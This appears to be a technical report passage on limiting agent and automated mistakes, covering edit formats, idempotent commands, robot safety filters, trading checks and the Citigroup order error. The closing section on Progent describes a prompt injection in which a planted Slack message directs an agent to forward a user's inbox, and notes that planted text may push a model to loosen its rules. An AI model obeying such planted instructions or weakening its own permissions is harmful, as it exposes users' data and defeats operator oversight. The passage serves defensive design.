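Models must also be able to write the format. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model, with 7 billion parameters, to use several formats and measured how often its first attempt solved a programming task. Rewriting the whole code solved 57.1% of tasks and patches that quote the surrounding lines solved 54.4%, but patches with line numbers solved only 14% to 38%. Line numbers are therefore a poor choice for both safety and success. Patches that replace a whole function solved 57.3%, so patching need not reduce accuracy. When the model could use either these patches or a full rewrite, whichever was shorter, it matched the accuracy of full rewriting and reduced cost and delay by over 30% on long code.

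Larger models working on whole projects show a similarly small penalty. *SWE-Edit* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used 500 real software faults from GitHub. GPT-5 made 93.4% of its search-and-replace edits without a formatting error, while three other models managed 76% to 82% on a subset of the faults. But after most failed edits, the agent only had to try again. In a separate comparison with a small model doing the editing, an agent restricted to search-and-replace fixed 69.4% of the faults, and one that could also rewrite whole files fixed 69.9%. The restriction raised the main agent's bill for the test from about $216 to $245.

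Some of that drawback is avoidable. Kim, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *CODESTRUCT*, let agents name a function within its class and file instead of quoting its text, and rejected any edit that would leave invalid code. For the three most capable models, failed edits fell by 76% to 88%, and the share of faults fixed rose by 1.2 to 5 percentage points. With the much weaker GPT-5-nano, runs that produced no change fell from 233 of 500 to 36. Kim and colleagues counted edits that failed visibly, so their results don't show whether silent failures also fell. Naming the class as well as the function should prevent many of the mix-ups that Althoubi found, but a harness should still refuse a name that matches two functions.

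Refusing doubtful edits also causes less trouble now that models have improved. According to *RepoLaunch* (2026), GPT-4 was stuck in a loop of failed edits in 23.4% of its failures in an early study, compared with less than 4% for recent models. The sensible default is therefore to require an exact quotation or an unambiguous name, and to accept the extra attempts.

Rewriting the whole file means the agent doesn't have to locate the text it wants to change, but it creates a larger problem. If a colleague changes the file after the agent reads it, the rewrite erases the colleague's work, and the harness has no failed match to report. Overwriting was the most common harm in Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents. A harness can prevent this kind of overwriting by computing a fingerprint, a short code derived from the file's contents, when the agent reads the file, and rejecting the rewrite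 if the fingerprint has changed. *Hashline Edit Format* describes a version for patches, in which the agent identifies text by such a code and the harness rejects the edit if the text has changed.

### Repeated commands and old information

Suppose the online shop has 100 mugs in stock and receives 10 more. The agent sends "add 10" and the server makes the change, but the reply gets lost. The harness therefore sends the command again, and the record shows 120 mugs instead of 110. If the agent had sent "set to 110", the repeat would have left the record at 110. Programmers call a command idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.

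The absolute command fails instead when the stock changes after the agent reads it but before the agent writes. Suppose the shop sells 30 mugs in that time. The stock is now 70, so the correct new figure is 80. "Add 10" gives 80, but "set to 110" erases the sale from the record, and the shop may then sell 30 mugs that it doesn't have. A retry can also erase a sale. If the first "set to 110" succeeds and a customer buys 5 mugs before the second arrives, the second changes 105 back to 110.

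The two standard remedies are request identifiers and conditional writes. A request identifier is a unique label that the harness attaches to a command and reuses on every retry. The server keeps a list of the identifiers it has handled, and if one arrives again, it returns the earlier result without running the command again. A conditional write is an absolute command that takes effect only if the current value is still the one the agent read.

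| Command | Sent twice (correct: 110) | 30 sold after the agent reads the stock (correct: 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 | 120 | 80 |
| Set to 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Add 10, with a request identifier | 110 | 80 |
| Set to 110 if the stock is still 100 | 110, second command refused | Refused, so the agent reads 70 and tries again |

Identifiers matter most for payments, which are relative commands, so sending "refund 40 dollars" twice refunds 80. The harness should create the identifier, not the model. If the model sees an error and writes a new request for the same refund, a new identifier would make it look like a different refund to the server. The harness can instead build the identifier from the purpose, such as "refund for order 1042", but this also blocks a second refund that the customer is owed. The command can also be made absolute, as in "bring the total refunded on order 1042 to 40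 dollars", which the harness can repeat safely as long as nobody else is changing that total. The server must save the identifier and the payment together, or a crash between the two could still allow a double payment.

A conditional write can go wrong when a value changes and then changes back. Suppose the agent's command "set to 110 if the stock is still 100" succeeds but the reply gets lost, and a customer then buys 10 mugs. The stock is 100 again, so the server accepts the agent's retry and records 110 mugs when there are 100. The usual solution is to give each record a version number that rises with every change and to make the command conditional on that number. The retry then fails because the first write and the purchase have each raised the version number.

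Some file edits are safe to retry, but others are not. An edit that replaces `limit = 10` with `limit = 20` fails harmlessly the second time because the old text is gone. An edit that inserts a line after `limit = 10` leaves that text in place, so a retry inserts the line again.

Conditional writes also become slow on records that change often. Kim and colleagues measured median delays of 4 to 12 seconds for a single call to a model. If the agent takes 8 seconds between reading the stock level and writing a new one, and other changes arrive at random every 10 seconds on average, the server will refuse about 55% of its writes. For a count, the model can instead request "add 10" and leave the harness to read, calculate and write within milliseconds. For a price or a paragraph of text, the refusal should go back to the model, since the other person's change may alter the right action.

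Neither remedy limits the size of a slip. A server will accept "set the price to 0 if it is still 40" as long as the price is 40. But this command contains both the old value and the new one, so the harness can calculate the cut of 40 dollars and refuse it if the cap is 2 dollars.

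## Capping the size of a robot's movements

A harness that can calculate how large a change would be still needs a rule for changes that are too large. If the command changes a price, the harness can refuse it and let the model try again. A robot arm takes 20 or 30 commands a second and may be holding a full cup, so its controller has to respond sensibly to every command, even a bad one. Engineers use four main rules, which differ in how they alter the arm's path and in what a model learns under them.

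### Four rules for a command that is too large

Clipping treats each number in a command separately. If aᵢ is one of the numbers and lowᵢ and highᵢ are its limits, the robot receives

clipped aᵢ = min(max(aᵢ, lowᵢ), highᵢ)

Suppose the model outputs a command to move a gripper 4 centimetres forward and 1 centimetre left, and the limit on each axis is 1 centimetre. Clipping turns (4, 1) into (1, 1), so the gripper sets off 45 degrees left of straight ahead instead of 14. If the model then receives a new observation and outputs the remaining (3, 0), the gripper still reaches its target, but it passes 7 millimetres to the side of the straight line, where it might hit something such as a glass. The first step is also 1.41 centimetres long, which is more than the limit seems to allow.

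Dividing both numbers by 4 gives (1, 0.25), which keeps the direction. A designer should shrink the whole movement this way unless there is a physical reason for each axis to have its own limit.

The other three rules need a test of whether an action is safe in the current state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes this test as φ(s, a), which is 1 if a program has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise.

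**Masking** removes the unsafe actions before the model chooses. If the model would pick action a with probability π(a|s), the masked probability is

φ(s, a) · π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all safe actions b)

If the model would go left, right or forward with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and forward is unsafe, the new probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0. For continuous commands, Krasowski and colleagues scale the full range down to the safe range. If the full range is −10 to 10 and the safe range is −2 to 2, a command of 5 becomes 1. This also shrinks commands that were already safe, so 1 becomes 0.2.

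**Replacement** runs the model's action if φ(s, a) = 1. Otherwise, it runs a substitute ψ(s), which may be a fallback, such as braking, or a random safe action.

**Projection** runs the safe action closest to the one the model chose:

the b that minimizes distance(a, b), subject to φ(s, b) = 1

The shape of the limit matters as much as the choice of rule. With straight-line distance and a separate limit on each axis, projection gives (1, 1), the same as clipping. If the limit is instead on the movement's total length, projection gives (0.97, 0.24), which keeps the original direction.

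### Control barrier functions

A fixed cap treats a 1-centimetre step beside a wine glass like a 1-centimetre step in open air. A control barrier function tightens the cap as the robot gets closer to danger. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a gripper near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The controller then permits only movements for which

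dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that the designer chooses. With α = 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the wall, but only at 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. It can move sideways or backwards as fast as it likes. Even if the gripper always approaches at the highest permitted speed, the distance shrinks as h(0) · e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. After one second, 1.35 of the original 10 centimetres remain.

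At each step the controller looks for the velocity u closest to the velocity the model asked for:

minimize |u − u_model|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h

This is projection, with the barrier condition as the safety test. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed the approach with cars in mind in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. Each projection is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot arm, where the filter takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

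Suppose the gripper is 5 centimetres from the wall, α is 2, and the model outputs a velocity of 30 centimetres per second towards the wall and 10 along it. The highest permitted approach speed is 10, so the solution is 10 in each direction. If the model outputs only movement towards the wall, the gripper slows almost to a stop near the wall and stays there. An arm whose goal lies directly behind an obstacle can get stuck in the same way. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes the general problem, which is that the optimization can create resting points other than the goal.

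The proof treats time as continuous, but a real controller holds each velocity until the next update. During an interval Δt, the gripper can cover at most a fraction α · Δt of the distance to a flat, fixed wall, so α · Δt must stay below 1. Hu and colleagues set α to 10 and update the velocity 20 times a second, so the gripper can cover at most half the remaining distance per update. With the same α and 5 updates a second, the product would be 2 and the gripper could hit the wall.

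### What the guarantee assumes

The wall example assumes that the gripper moves at exactly the commanded velocity. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) states that a real arm's motors must follow the commanded velocity closely enough. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies what happens when the model of the motion is wrong. In the wall example, if the gripper can approach up to w faster than commanded, h can fall as low as −w/α. With an error of 1 centimetre per second and α = 2, the controller should therefore treat the wall as half a centimetre closer than it is.

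The arm also needs enough force to slow down. An arm moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop. A better choice of h than distance alone is therefore the distance minus the braking distance, v²/(2b), where v is the arm's speed and b is its maximum deceleration. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) has a section on motor limits.

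Sometimes no permitted command satisfies the condition, for example when an obstacle approaches faster than the arm can retreat. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then makes an emergency stop. The one in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) runs the model's original command and logs the event, so it does not limit the arm's movement in these dangerous situations. A designer should find out which of these a filter does before relying on it.

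The sensors are usually the weakest point. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system identifies the right object and fits a shape that fully encloses it. Their robot still collided in 31% of simulated attempts with the filter on. They attribute the collisions to misidentified, badly located or underestimated obstacles, and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover.

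Robots collide less often when the protection covers everything that moves with the arm and tracks obstacles more accurately. Wilkinson and colleagues' robot collided in 8.8% of attempts when the calculation included the whole arm and whatever it was holding, and in 23.3% when they left out the held object. For an obstacle that moved 30 centimetres, Agarwal measured collisions in 30.3% of attempts when the filter used only the obstacle's starting position, 22.4% when it tracked the obstacle by camera, and 18.4% when the simulator supplied the true shape and position. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests learned filters, which also worked more reliably with true positions than with images.

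A more detailed map of the surroundings can make matters worse because the robot moves further while the map is being processed. Wilkinson and colleagues needed about 2 seconds per update for a map with half-centimetre cells, and a hand moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in that time. Their solution combines a coarse map of the whole workspace with a finer one around the task. Each update takes 8.5 milliseconds, during which the hand moves about 4 millimetres.

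### An early comparison of masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three rules before researchers began putting such filters on robots that follow written instructions. They trained five reinforcement learning algorithms, ten times each, on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that could move only in a vertical plane. Their safety test accepted an action only if every state it could lead to under limited random disturbance still had a safe action available.

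All three rules prevented every violation during training and afterwards. The table gives the average reward on the drone task after training for three of the algorithms. Values closer to zero are better.

| Rule | TD3 | PPO, continuous commands | PPO, fixed list of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Masking | −0.16 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | −0.19 | −0.39 | −0.13 |
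| Replacement by a fallback | −0.26 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Projection | −0.25 | −0.31 | −0.34 |

Without a filter, the first two algorithms had violation rates of about 95%, and every rule improved their reward. The third learned to stay safe without a filter, and every rule lowered its reward, though random replacement lowered it only slightly. Many of the differences between rules are small compared with the variation between runs.

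Replacement did best on average over the five algorithms. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless a barrier function is already available. Small rounding errors sometimes left projection's optimization problem without a solution. Projection also puts the system at the edge of the safe region, which leaves less room at the next step.

These tasks had few moving parts and known physics, so the ranking may not carry over to an arm on a cluttered table. Most later filters for such arms use projection anyway, probably because the nearest safe movement usually still advances the task, unlike a random one.

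### Safety filters on robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Four teams added barrier filters to the same model, π0.5, without retraining it. They tested it on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks to which Hu and colleagues added obstacles. Each pair in the table gives the figure without the filter, then the figure with it. Park and colleagues' figures are averages over their groups of tasks.

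| Study | Obstacles | Attempts with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Still | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues | Still | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues | Moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Still | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Agarwal | Moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

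The teams counted collisions in different ways, so comparisons within each row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. Within the rows, the filters prevented more than half of the collisions and, on average, barely reduced the number of completed tasks. Task completion often rose with a filter, because a collision can ruin the task, for instance when a fallen obstacle hides the object the robot needs.

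Success rates fell on some types of task, which the averages do not show. In Hu and colleagues' tests, success on tasks with several stages fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. In Wilkinson and colleagues' tests, success on tasks that varied the target object fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, although the share completed without a collision rose from 20.8% to 38.2%. Some of these failures occurred because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

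In Agarwal's tests with stationary obstacles, the share of attempts that ended with neither a collision nor a finished task rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. This is a good trade for someone limiting damage, though the robot does nothing useful in those attempts.

The remaining collisions were also milder. The obstacle typically moved 33 millimetres in collisions with a filter, compared with 148 millimetres in those without one. On a small physical arm, Agarwal counted contact with the obstacle in 11 of 16 attempts without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11. The sample is small, but the results agree with the simulations. However, none of these filters caps the damage, since each still let some collisions through.

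### Braking instead of steering away

A barrier filter pushes the arm off its planned path, but the filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) keeps the arm on that path and changes only its speed. Many times a second, it calculates everywhere a person's hand could be by the time the arm has stopped, given a maximum hand speed. If the arm could meet the hand while moving too fast, the filter brakes the arm.

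The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and used a fork to feed a model of a face. Without the filter, the robot broke the safety rules 56% of the time and completed 79% of its attempts. With it, the researchers recorded no violations and the robot completed 80%. One of the models controlling the arm was SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, which took the blocks from the moving hand. With the filter, its violations fell from 41% of the time to none, and its success rate rose from 77% to 80%.

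On the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tried a barrier filter. The robot completed 43% of its attempts with that filter and 80% with braking. The barrier filter often pushed the arm into positions absent from the training demonstrations, and the model could not continue the task from there. The gap was wider in simulation, where the robot completed 4% of its attempts with the barrier filter and 69% with braking.

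Braking works when the obstacle will move away, as a hand does. An arm that brakes for a vase will wait in front of it indefinitely. To get around a fixed obstacle, the arm needs a barrier filter or a new plan.

### Training with the cap or without it

A model trained without a cap has not learned to stay within one. In Agarwal's tests, the filter corrected about a quarter of all commands. The model produces ten commands at a time and receives no information about the corrections until its next observation, so it can keep commanding movement in a direction that the filter has blocked. Hu and colleagues saw a related failure, in which the arm rose over an obstacle to a height that was rare in the training data and then behaved erratically.

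Training with the cap in place does not automatically solve this. In reinforcement learning, a program tries varied commands and shifts towards those that earned more reward. Suppose the limit is 1, and the program draws its commands from a bell curve centred on 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 31% of the commands exceed 1, and clipping reduces them all to 1. Commands of 1.1 and 3 then produce the same movement and the same reward, so training does not discourage the program from issuing a 3. If the centre of the curve drifts to 3, almost every command is clipped to 1, and the program hardly ever tries a gentler movement that might have worked better.

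Krasowski and colleagues describe the same pile-up at the boundary for projection in general. Their results also suggest that projection teaches an agent little about staying inside the limit. After they trained an agent on the drone task with the SAC algorithm, projection still changed 52% of its commands, compared with 5% under random replacement. This may be because projection substitutes a command close to the one the agent chose, so exceeding the limit has little consequence for the agent.

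How often the filter overrides the model also depends on which action the training program records. PPO's updates assume that the current model chose the recorded action. When Krasowski and colleagues tested PPO with continuous commands and random replacement, the filter ended up overriding 86% of commands if the program recorded the substitute action and 23% if it recorded the model's own choice. The rate fell to 10% when the program recorded the model's choice and also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the filter overrode a command. The version with the penalty also earned the highest reward of the three, though Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other tasks a program might learn to exploit such a penalty.

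With suitable training, the cap need not limit what the robot eventually achieves. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, given enough training, learning under a filter can reach the same performance as learning that takes the safety constraints into account directly. The result does not cover how long the training takes.

In experiments, *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that including the filter in training led to faster learning, better final performance and less chattering, which is rapid switching between commands. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) recommends using the same filter in training and in operation, so that the robot learns strategies that seldom trigger it. Someone who buys a finished model cannot do this, so they should measure how often the filter intervenes. A high rate means the filter is steering much of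 the robot's movement, which it was not designed to do.

### Speed and force near people

Because filters sometimes fail, the arm should also move slowly enough that a collision does little harm. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, limits the speed of the tool to 250 millimetres per second when a person is programming the robot from inside its guarded area.

For normal operation near people, Römer and colleagues implement two modes from ISO/TS 15066. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before anyone can touch it. In power and force limiting, contact is acceptable as long as it stays below the thresholds for pain and injury, which the specification sets separately for each part of the body. For a hand, it allows 140 newtons if the robot traps it against something and 280 newtons in a brief impact.

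Römer and colleagues limit energy instead of force. They allow 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 joules for a trapped one, and 0.001 joules for an impact near the eye. An energy limit is convenient because a designer can convert it directly into a speed limit.

Suppose the moving part of an arm behaves like a mass of 4 kilograms. Its controller takes 0.1 seconds to react and can then brake at 2 metres per second squared. At speed v, the kinetic energy is ½mv² and the stopping distance is 0.1v + v²/4. The last column adds the distance a person walks towards the robot while it stops, at the 1.6 metres per second that ISO/TS 15066 assumes when nothing measures the person's speed.

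| Speed | Impact energy | Stopping distance | Gap needed from a walking person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 2 J | 35 cm | 131 cm |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.5 J | 11 cm | 67 cm |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.125 J | 4 cm | 40 cm |

Halving a robot's speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. Its stopping distance falls only to about a third, because the distance it covers before braking starts is halved, not quartered. A real installation also needs a margin for errors in measuring positions.

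At 0.25 metres per second, this arm is below the limit for a hand that is free to move, but the limit for a trapped hand is about 0.08 metres per second. Redesigning the workspace so that the arm cannot trap a hand is often cheaper than running everything at that speed.

A robot arm needs a force limit as well as a speed limit. When an obstacle blocked the arm that added each relative command to its previous target, the arm was pushing with 150 newtons after 30 commands. That is above the limit for a trapped hand, even though the arm was barely moving. The motor controller should therefore cap force directly. Both caps work whether or not a camera has detected the person, so they can support a worst-case guarantee, which a filter that relies on vision cannot.

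Slower movements make tasks take longer. In Wilkinson and colleagues' simulations, successful attempts took 8.5% longer with the filter, averaging 174 steps instead of 161. In Römer and colleagues' sorting task beside a person, the arm took longer with the barrier filter (35.8 seconds) than with braking (32.6 seconds), because the model needed several seconds to recover after the filter pushed the arm aside.

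These are laboratory tasks, and the time lost in a factory depends on how much of the cycle is fast movement. If a 12-second cycle includes 6 seconds of fast movement, halving the speed lengthens the cycle by 50%, to 18 seconds. If the robot slows down only when someone is near, and that happens in one cycle out of five, the average cycle is 13.2 seconds, or 10% longer. But slowing down only near people depends on a sensor that reliably detects them, so it gives a weaker guarantee than a constant speed limit.

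## Capping orders, payments and tool calls

Software that checks a payment or a stock market order can refuse it and ask for a corrected one, because these actions, unlike a robot's next movement, can usually wait. Stockbrokers have years of experience with such checks, including some expensive failures.

### Four checks on an order

Suppose a customer wants to buy 2,000 shares at 40 dollars each. Before the order reaches the exchange, the broker's software compares it with four limits. Here the limits are invented:

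- **Maximum quantity:** 10,000 shares.
- **Maximum value:** 250,000 dollars, where value is the price times the number of shares.
- **Price collar:** within 5% of the last traded price.
- **Credit limit:** 1 million dollars for all the customer's orders that day.

Each check catches slips that the others miss.

| Slip | Order sent | Check that rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Two extra zeros, in a 50-cent stock | 100,000 shares at 0.50 (50,000 dollars) | Quantity |
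| Wrong stock, at 300 dollars a share | 2,000 shares at 300 (600,000 dollars) | Value |
| Price and quantity swapped | 40 shares at 2,000 (80,000 dollars) | Price collar |
| Right order sent 13 times | 2,000 shares at 40, each time | Credit limit, on the thirteenth |
| Selling instead of buying | 2,000 shares at 40 | None |

The swapped order has exactly the right value, so only the collar stops it. No size limit can stop the last order, because every number in it is correct.

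The United States and the European Union both require checks of this kind. In the US, Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011) requires brokers to prevent erroneous orders "by rejecting orders that exceed appropriate price or size parameters". Brokers must also reject apparent duplicates and orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold. The broker, not the customer, must control these limits. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

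The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires price collars and maximum order values and volumes for every instrument that a firm trades by algorithm. A firm may submit an order that its own checks have blocked, but only as a temporary exception for that trade. Risk management staff must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* also requires trading venues to run their own collars and size limits.

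### How well firms apply the checks

Most trading firms have pre-trade checks, but many manage them poorly. European supervisors examined these checks in 2024, following up on a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. According to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), most firms had built the checks into their trading, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade checks at all ten of the trading firms it covered in Britain. At some of them, though, it was unclear who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff did not understand how they worked.

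FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists more specific faults in its *Market Access Rule*: some firms set limits too loosely for their business, raised a limit for a day without making sure it returned to its old value, or exempted some types of order from the price check. These reviews describe whether the checks exist and who manages them, but don't measure how many bad orders the checks stopped.

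The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) responded with guidance for firms and national supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It separates hard blocks, which neither the trader nor the trading desk can override, from soft blocks, which warn the trader at a lower threshold. Firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. Traders must not get around a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

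### Citigroup's 444-billion-dollar basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders for $444 billion. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024) that follows the orders through each of the firm's systems.

The trader was hedging part of a client's trade by selling a basket (a group of shares traded together) that copied a share index. The tool the desk could otherwise have used to build the basket was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. That system had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. One unit was worth 7,684.40 dollars, so the basket came to 444 billion dollars,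 spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the screen displayed the correct total.

A pop-up then showed 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft warning, at the bottom of the list, was supposed to flag any basket above 100 million dollars, but because of the missing price it stated only that the software could not find the basket's value. A final confirmation box then gave the value of what remained, about 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK".

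| Stage | Orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Intended basket | – | 58 million |
| Basket as entered | 349 | 444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | 248 billion |
| Refused by the trading algorithm's system | 7 | 7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | 189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | 163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | – | 1.4 billion |

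The trading algorithm sold so little of the 189 billion mainly because it was designed to spread its sales over the whole day. The monitoring staff did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. The trader noticed the error after 11 minutes, when another system showed a position far from the expected one, and cancelled the orders about three minutes later. By then an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close.

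Citigroup lost $48 million. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling early.

### What a hard cap achieves when it is too high

Citigroup's order system had two hard blocks, which stopped any order for a single stock above 2 billion dollars or 200 million shares. They removed more than half of the basket's value, but the rest was still about 3,400 times what the trader had intended.

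The average order in the intended basket was worth about 166,000 dollars. The error multiplied every order by about 7,700, which raised the average to 1.3 billion dollars, well below the limit of 2 billion. The limit could therefore catch only orders intended to be worth more than about 260,000 dollars, which were those for the largest companies in the index.

A limit on each stock also doesn't cap the total value of a basket. Citigroup cut its limit per stock from 2 billion to 250 million dollars three days after the error, but 349 orders just below the new limit would still total 87 billion. The basket was not subject to a hard block on its total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had had such a block since 2013, set at 4 billion dollars by 2022. The FCA concluded that a block of this kind would have cancelled every order. A hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily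 trading volume would also have cancelled them all. Citigroup already had one, but it covered only orders that went to the market by a different route.

London adopted the 4-billion-dollar limit 11 days after the error. The limit is 69 times the size of the basket the trader intended to sell and nearly three times what Citigroup sold that morning. A basket entered at 50 times its intended size, or 2.9 billion dollars, would still be allowed. The limit rules out a catastrophe, but to catch smaller errors the desk still relies on warnings that a trader can dismiss and on someone noticing in time.

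Limits can also be loosened or stop working over time. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised this to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the error two years later. In a separate system for quoting prices to clients, traders changed the maximum size about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they did not know they needed. In January 2021, when engineers switched off one redundant check, a software fault switched off the volume and price checks too. A temporary increase should therefore expire automatically, and someone should regularly send an oversized test order to confirm that the system still rejects it.

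### Halting a whole market

When a bad order gets past both the broker and the exchange, price bands and trading halts can limit how far it moves the market. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* traces the US version to a pilot of single-stock circuit breakers after the 2010 Flash Crash. Its successor, limit up-limit down, prevents trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, normally 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

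Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening, the system paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 stocks and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That is hard to do when trading in either keeps pausing, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

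China's experience was worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main index had risen or fallen 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when its loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the system the next day.

Critics argue that a halt draws prices towards it. Someone who plans to sell this week and sees the market down 5% has a reason to sell at once, before trading closes at 7%. If enough people do this, their sales cause the closure they feared. But a market that has dropped 5% on bad news may well drop further without any halt, so the rule may not have caused the second fall. The distance between the limits may also matter. The US market has halts at 7% and 13% and closes at 20%. In March 2020 it reached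 the first limit on four days but never reached the second. These episodes cannot settle the argument, because nobody knows what either market would have done without the rules.

A cap on one firm's orders does not create this rush, because other traders don't know where the cap is set. The same goes for a cap on a single agent's payments. A payment company that froze every customer's account once suspicious activity reached a set level would be closer to the Chinese case, since customers who saw the freeze coming would hurry to move their money.

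### Limits on an agent's tool calls

ESMA asks trading firms to consider the risks of signals from neural networks and generative AI when they design their limits. The checks can remain ordinary software, because a maximum order value works the same way whether a person or a model chose the size of the order.

The same approach works for tool calls, which have a name and a set of labelled values. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on its values. For the online shop, one might be

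allow refund if order = 1042 and amount ≤ 40

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an error explaining why, so that the agent can try something else.

The right rules depend on the task, so a language model writes them from the user's request and revises them as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read messages and post to Slack. When the agent finds the right Slack account, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One message contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to obey, but the call fails because no rule allows it to send email.

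A model that can write rules could write bad ones, so a separate program compares each new list of permissions with the old one. A list that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds any needs approval, which can come from a person. In tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, 6% of the updates needed approval.

On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without the rules and 1.0% with them. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before.

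These results are for attacks, and the benefit for slips is probably smaller. An attacker usually needs a tool or recipient unrelated to the task, so the call is easy to block. A slip often uses the right tool with a wrong value. If the model misreads a request to refund 40 dollars as 400, it may write a rule that permits 400, and the approval step won't catch this because it examines only later changes. The harness should take limits on amounts and recipients from a source the model did not write, such as the shop's record of what the customer paid.

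*Progent* has other weak points. A review of such defences, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), points out that people make errors writing rules by hand, and that the rules don't cover an agent's replies. It also warns that planted text may lead the model to loosen the rules. The approval step addresses this last problem, but an operator can set Progent to approve every request automatically, which removes the protection.

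The payment company can also enforce a cap through a narrow credential. If it issues the shop a key that works only for refunds of up to 200 dollars, the limit holds even when the agent finds a way around the harness. If a payment service offers no such key, the owner can give the agent a separate account and keep little money in it. The balance then caps the loss, as long as the account has no overdraft and does not refill automatically.

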